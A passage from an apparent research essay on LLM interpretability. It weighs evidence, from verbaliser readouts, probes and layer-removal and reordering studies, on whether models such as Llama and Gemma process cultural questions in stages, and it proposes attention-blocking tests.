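An early first mention can also be misleading. In Gemma, the United States appears at layer 14.4 on *BLEnD*, more than three layers before any other country. But when asked directly, the verbaliser names it in only 23.5% of cases, the third-lowest rate of the ten countries. The United States is also the most common wrong answer for seven of the nine other countries. Gemma's early mention of the United States on American questions may therefore be a default that happens to be right. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers promote frequent tokens as guesses, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. This could contribute, because a country that appears often in text would then appear early for any question, including questions about it.

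Training a linear probe on the same hidden states, with equal numbers of examples for each country, would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What the probe should find |
|---|---|
| Llama needs more layers for Algeria | Accuracy for Algeria rises later than for Spain but reaches a similar level |
| Llama represents Algeria more weakly | Accuracy rises at the same depth but stays lower |
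| The verbaliser is less sensitive to Algeria | Accuracy for Algeria is as early and as high as for Spain |

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Yu and colleagues suggest targeted training to strengthen the middle layers for less-represented cultures. If the verbaliser is the cause, that training would target a problem Llama doesn't have.

### The case for stages

The order from topic to culture to answer appears in three models from different companies and on two datasets, so a quirk of one model or one set of questions can't explain it. The verbalisers also don't produce this order regardless of the input, since the published descriptions for a science question don't mention culture. But a bias in the procedure could still explain the order, because Yu and colleagues used the same training data for all their verbalisers, and the same labelling model and label definitions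 throughout.

Work on factual recall also suggests that processing happens in stages. Yu and colleagues compare their result with that of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), who found that early layers add many related concepts to a representation and later layers select the relevant ones. On that account, a question about Ethiopia would first activate many East African associations, and the model would then pick injera from among them. This is a reason to expect the answer to depend on an earlier step, although Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied facts in general.

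The best evidence for stages comes from interventions. Arif and colleagues found that a false norm affects Llama's answer mainly through four middle layers. Veselovsky and colleagues changed which country's answer Gemma chose only when they patched the middle of the network. In both cases, cultural information affects the answer within a limited range of layers, as it would have to if processing happened in stages.

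This evidence supports the step from culture to answer better than the step from topic to culture. A model needs information about the country to choose between injera and a Japanese lunch. But it doesn't need the topic to identify the country in "What is a common school cafeteria food in Ethiopia?", because the question states both and a model could process them in parallel. Even if information about the topic reaches the instruction tokens first, the model may not use it to identify the country.

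### Removing and reordering layers

If each layer of a model needed the result of the one before, removing or swapping layers should ruin its answers. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers and found that only the first was crucial, while removing any other barely made the model worse at predicting text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

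*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports experiments on Llama-2-7B and BERT. Performance declined gradually when the middle layers ran in random or even reversed order. In another test, the middle layers all received the same input, worked in parallel and passed on the average of their results. Performance again declined gradually on every benchmark except one made up of math word problems.

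These results rule out a chain in which every layer is a separate, indispensable step, but not stages that span several layers, since the other layers in a stage could make up for a missing one. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, in which a model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the content, then turns those features into candidates for the next word, and finally sharpens the prediction. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token, such as those involved in recalling facts, may be processed differently. In this scheme, the answer to any question, cultural or not, would become visible only in late layers.

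The averages also don't show which predictions changed. Lad and colleagues measured accuracy on a million tokens of general text, where many next words are easy to guess. The models lost 5% to 28% of their accuracy, and the lost predictions could include a large share of the rare facts needed to answer cultural questions. The exception for mathematics suggests that order matters most when one step needs the result of another, so repeating the experiment on cultural questions would be informative.

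Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer depends on earlier ones by skipping one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-70B, on ten mathematical word problems, and recording how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later computation considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed it little but still affected the model's next word. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the current token, in steps that are largely independent of each other. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models trained on proteins, except in ESM3, whose earliest layers mattered least.

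In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. CulTrace reads the tokens of the instruction, which come before the answer. If the same holds for cultural questions, whatever a verbaliser finds at those tokens after about layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B has little influence on the answer. Arif and colleagues' experiment on that model supports this, since erasing the norm after the middle layers had little effect. A description that first names Algeria at layer 22 would then come too late to be a step towards the answer. When Llama answers an Algerian question correctly, the information must have left those tokens at an earlier layer or reached the answer by another route.

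Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They compared math problems of different difficulty, and questions that required combining different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. They found no sign that the harder ones relied more on later layers, which counts against the idea that a model uses extra layers for unfamiliar countries. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that models settle easy predictions, such as function words, in early layers and use later ones to recall facts. This seems to conflict with the first result, but the two measure different things. The second paper follows the model's top predictions through the layers, and a weakly supported answer can take longer to become the top prediction even if computing it used no extra depth.

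### Tests for a claim about stages

Before claiming that the order of layers shows stages of processing, a researcher should measure how well the verbaliser reads each kind of content. Sentences that name a topic or a country, such as "The next question is about Algeria", would provide hidden states whose content is known. The researcher could record how often the verbaliser names that content at each layer, then set a separate threshold for each kind so that all are equally easy to detect. Where every layer has its own adapter, the researcher could also read the same layer 12 state with the adapters for layers 12 and 13. If the descriptions differ, part of the order comes from the verbaliser.

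The order should then hold for individual questions. A study should report what share of questions follow it, at more than one threshold, and give both the first layer that mentions a country and the layer from which the mentions persist. These two measures can differ. In the Korean example, a first mention of the wrong country came eight layers before the first mention of the right one. A linear probe at the same tokens should find the same order when comparisons are restricted to questions of similar length and wording.

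Reordering the layers would test whether they depend on one another across the whole model. If running Llama's middle layers in parallel reduces its accuracy on cultural questions only as much as on ordinary questions, the model probably doesn't need to work through topic, culture and answer in turn within those layers. If accuracy on cultural questions falls as sharply as it does on mathematical ones, some step needs the result of another, though the test wouldn't show which.

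The decisive test of whether a later step depends on an earlier one is to block the earlier step and see whether the later one fails. For example, a researcher could stop all later tokens from attending to "school cafeteria food" in the early layers and check whether a probe still finds Ethiopia at its usual depth. If it does, the model identifies the topic first but doesn't need it to identify the culture.

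To test whether the answer depends on working out the culture, the researcher could block attention to "Ethiopia" only in the layers where the country normally becomes readable. Blocking attention to an equally long stretch of other words, and to "Ethiopia" in a later band of layers, would show whether any damage is specific to that word and depth. The researcher should judge the result by the answer Llama writes, because a verbaliser may stop mentioning Ethiopia just because less information about the word reaches the tokens it reads. If Llama still answers "injera", it did not need to work out the country in those layers. If it names another country's school lunch, the answer depends on the culture step, but the model can still identify the topic without it.
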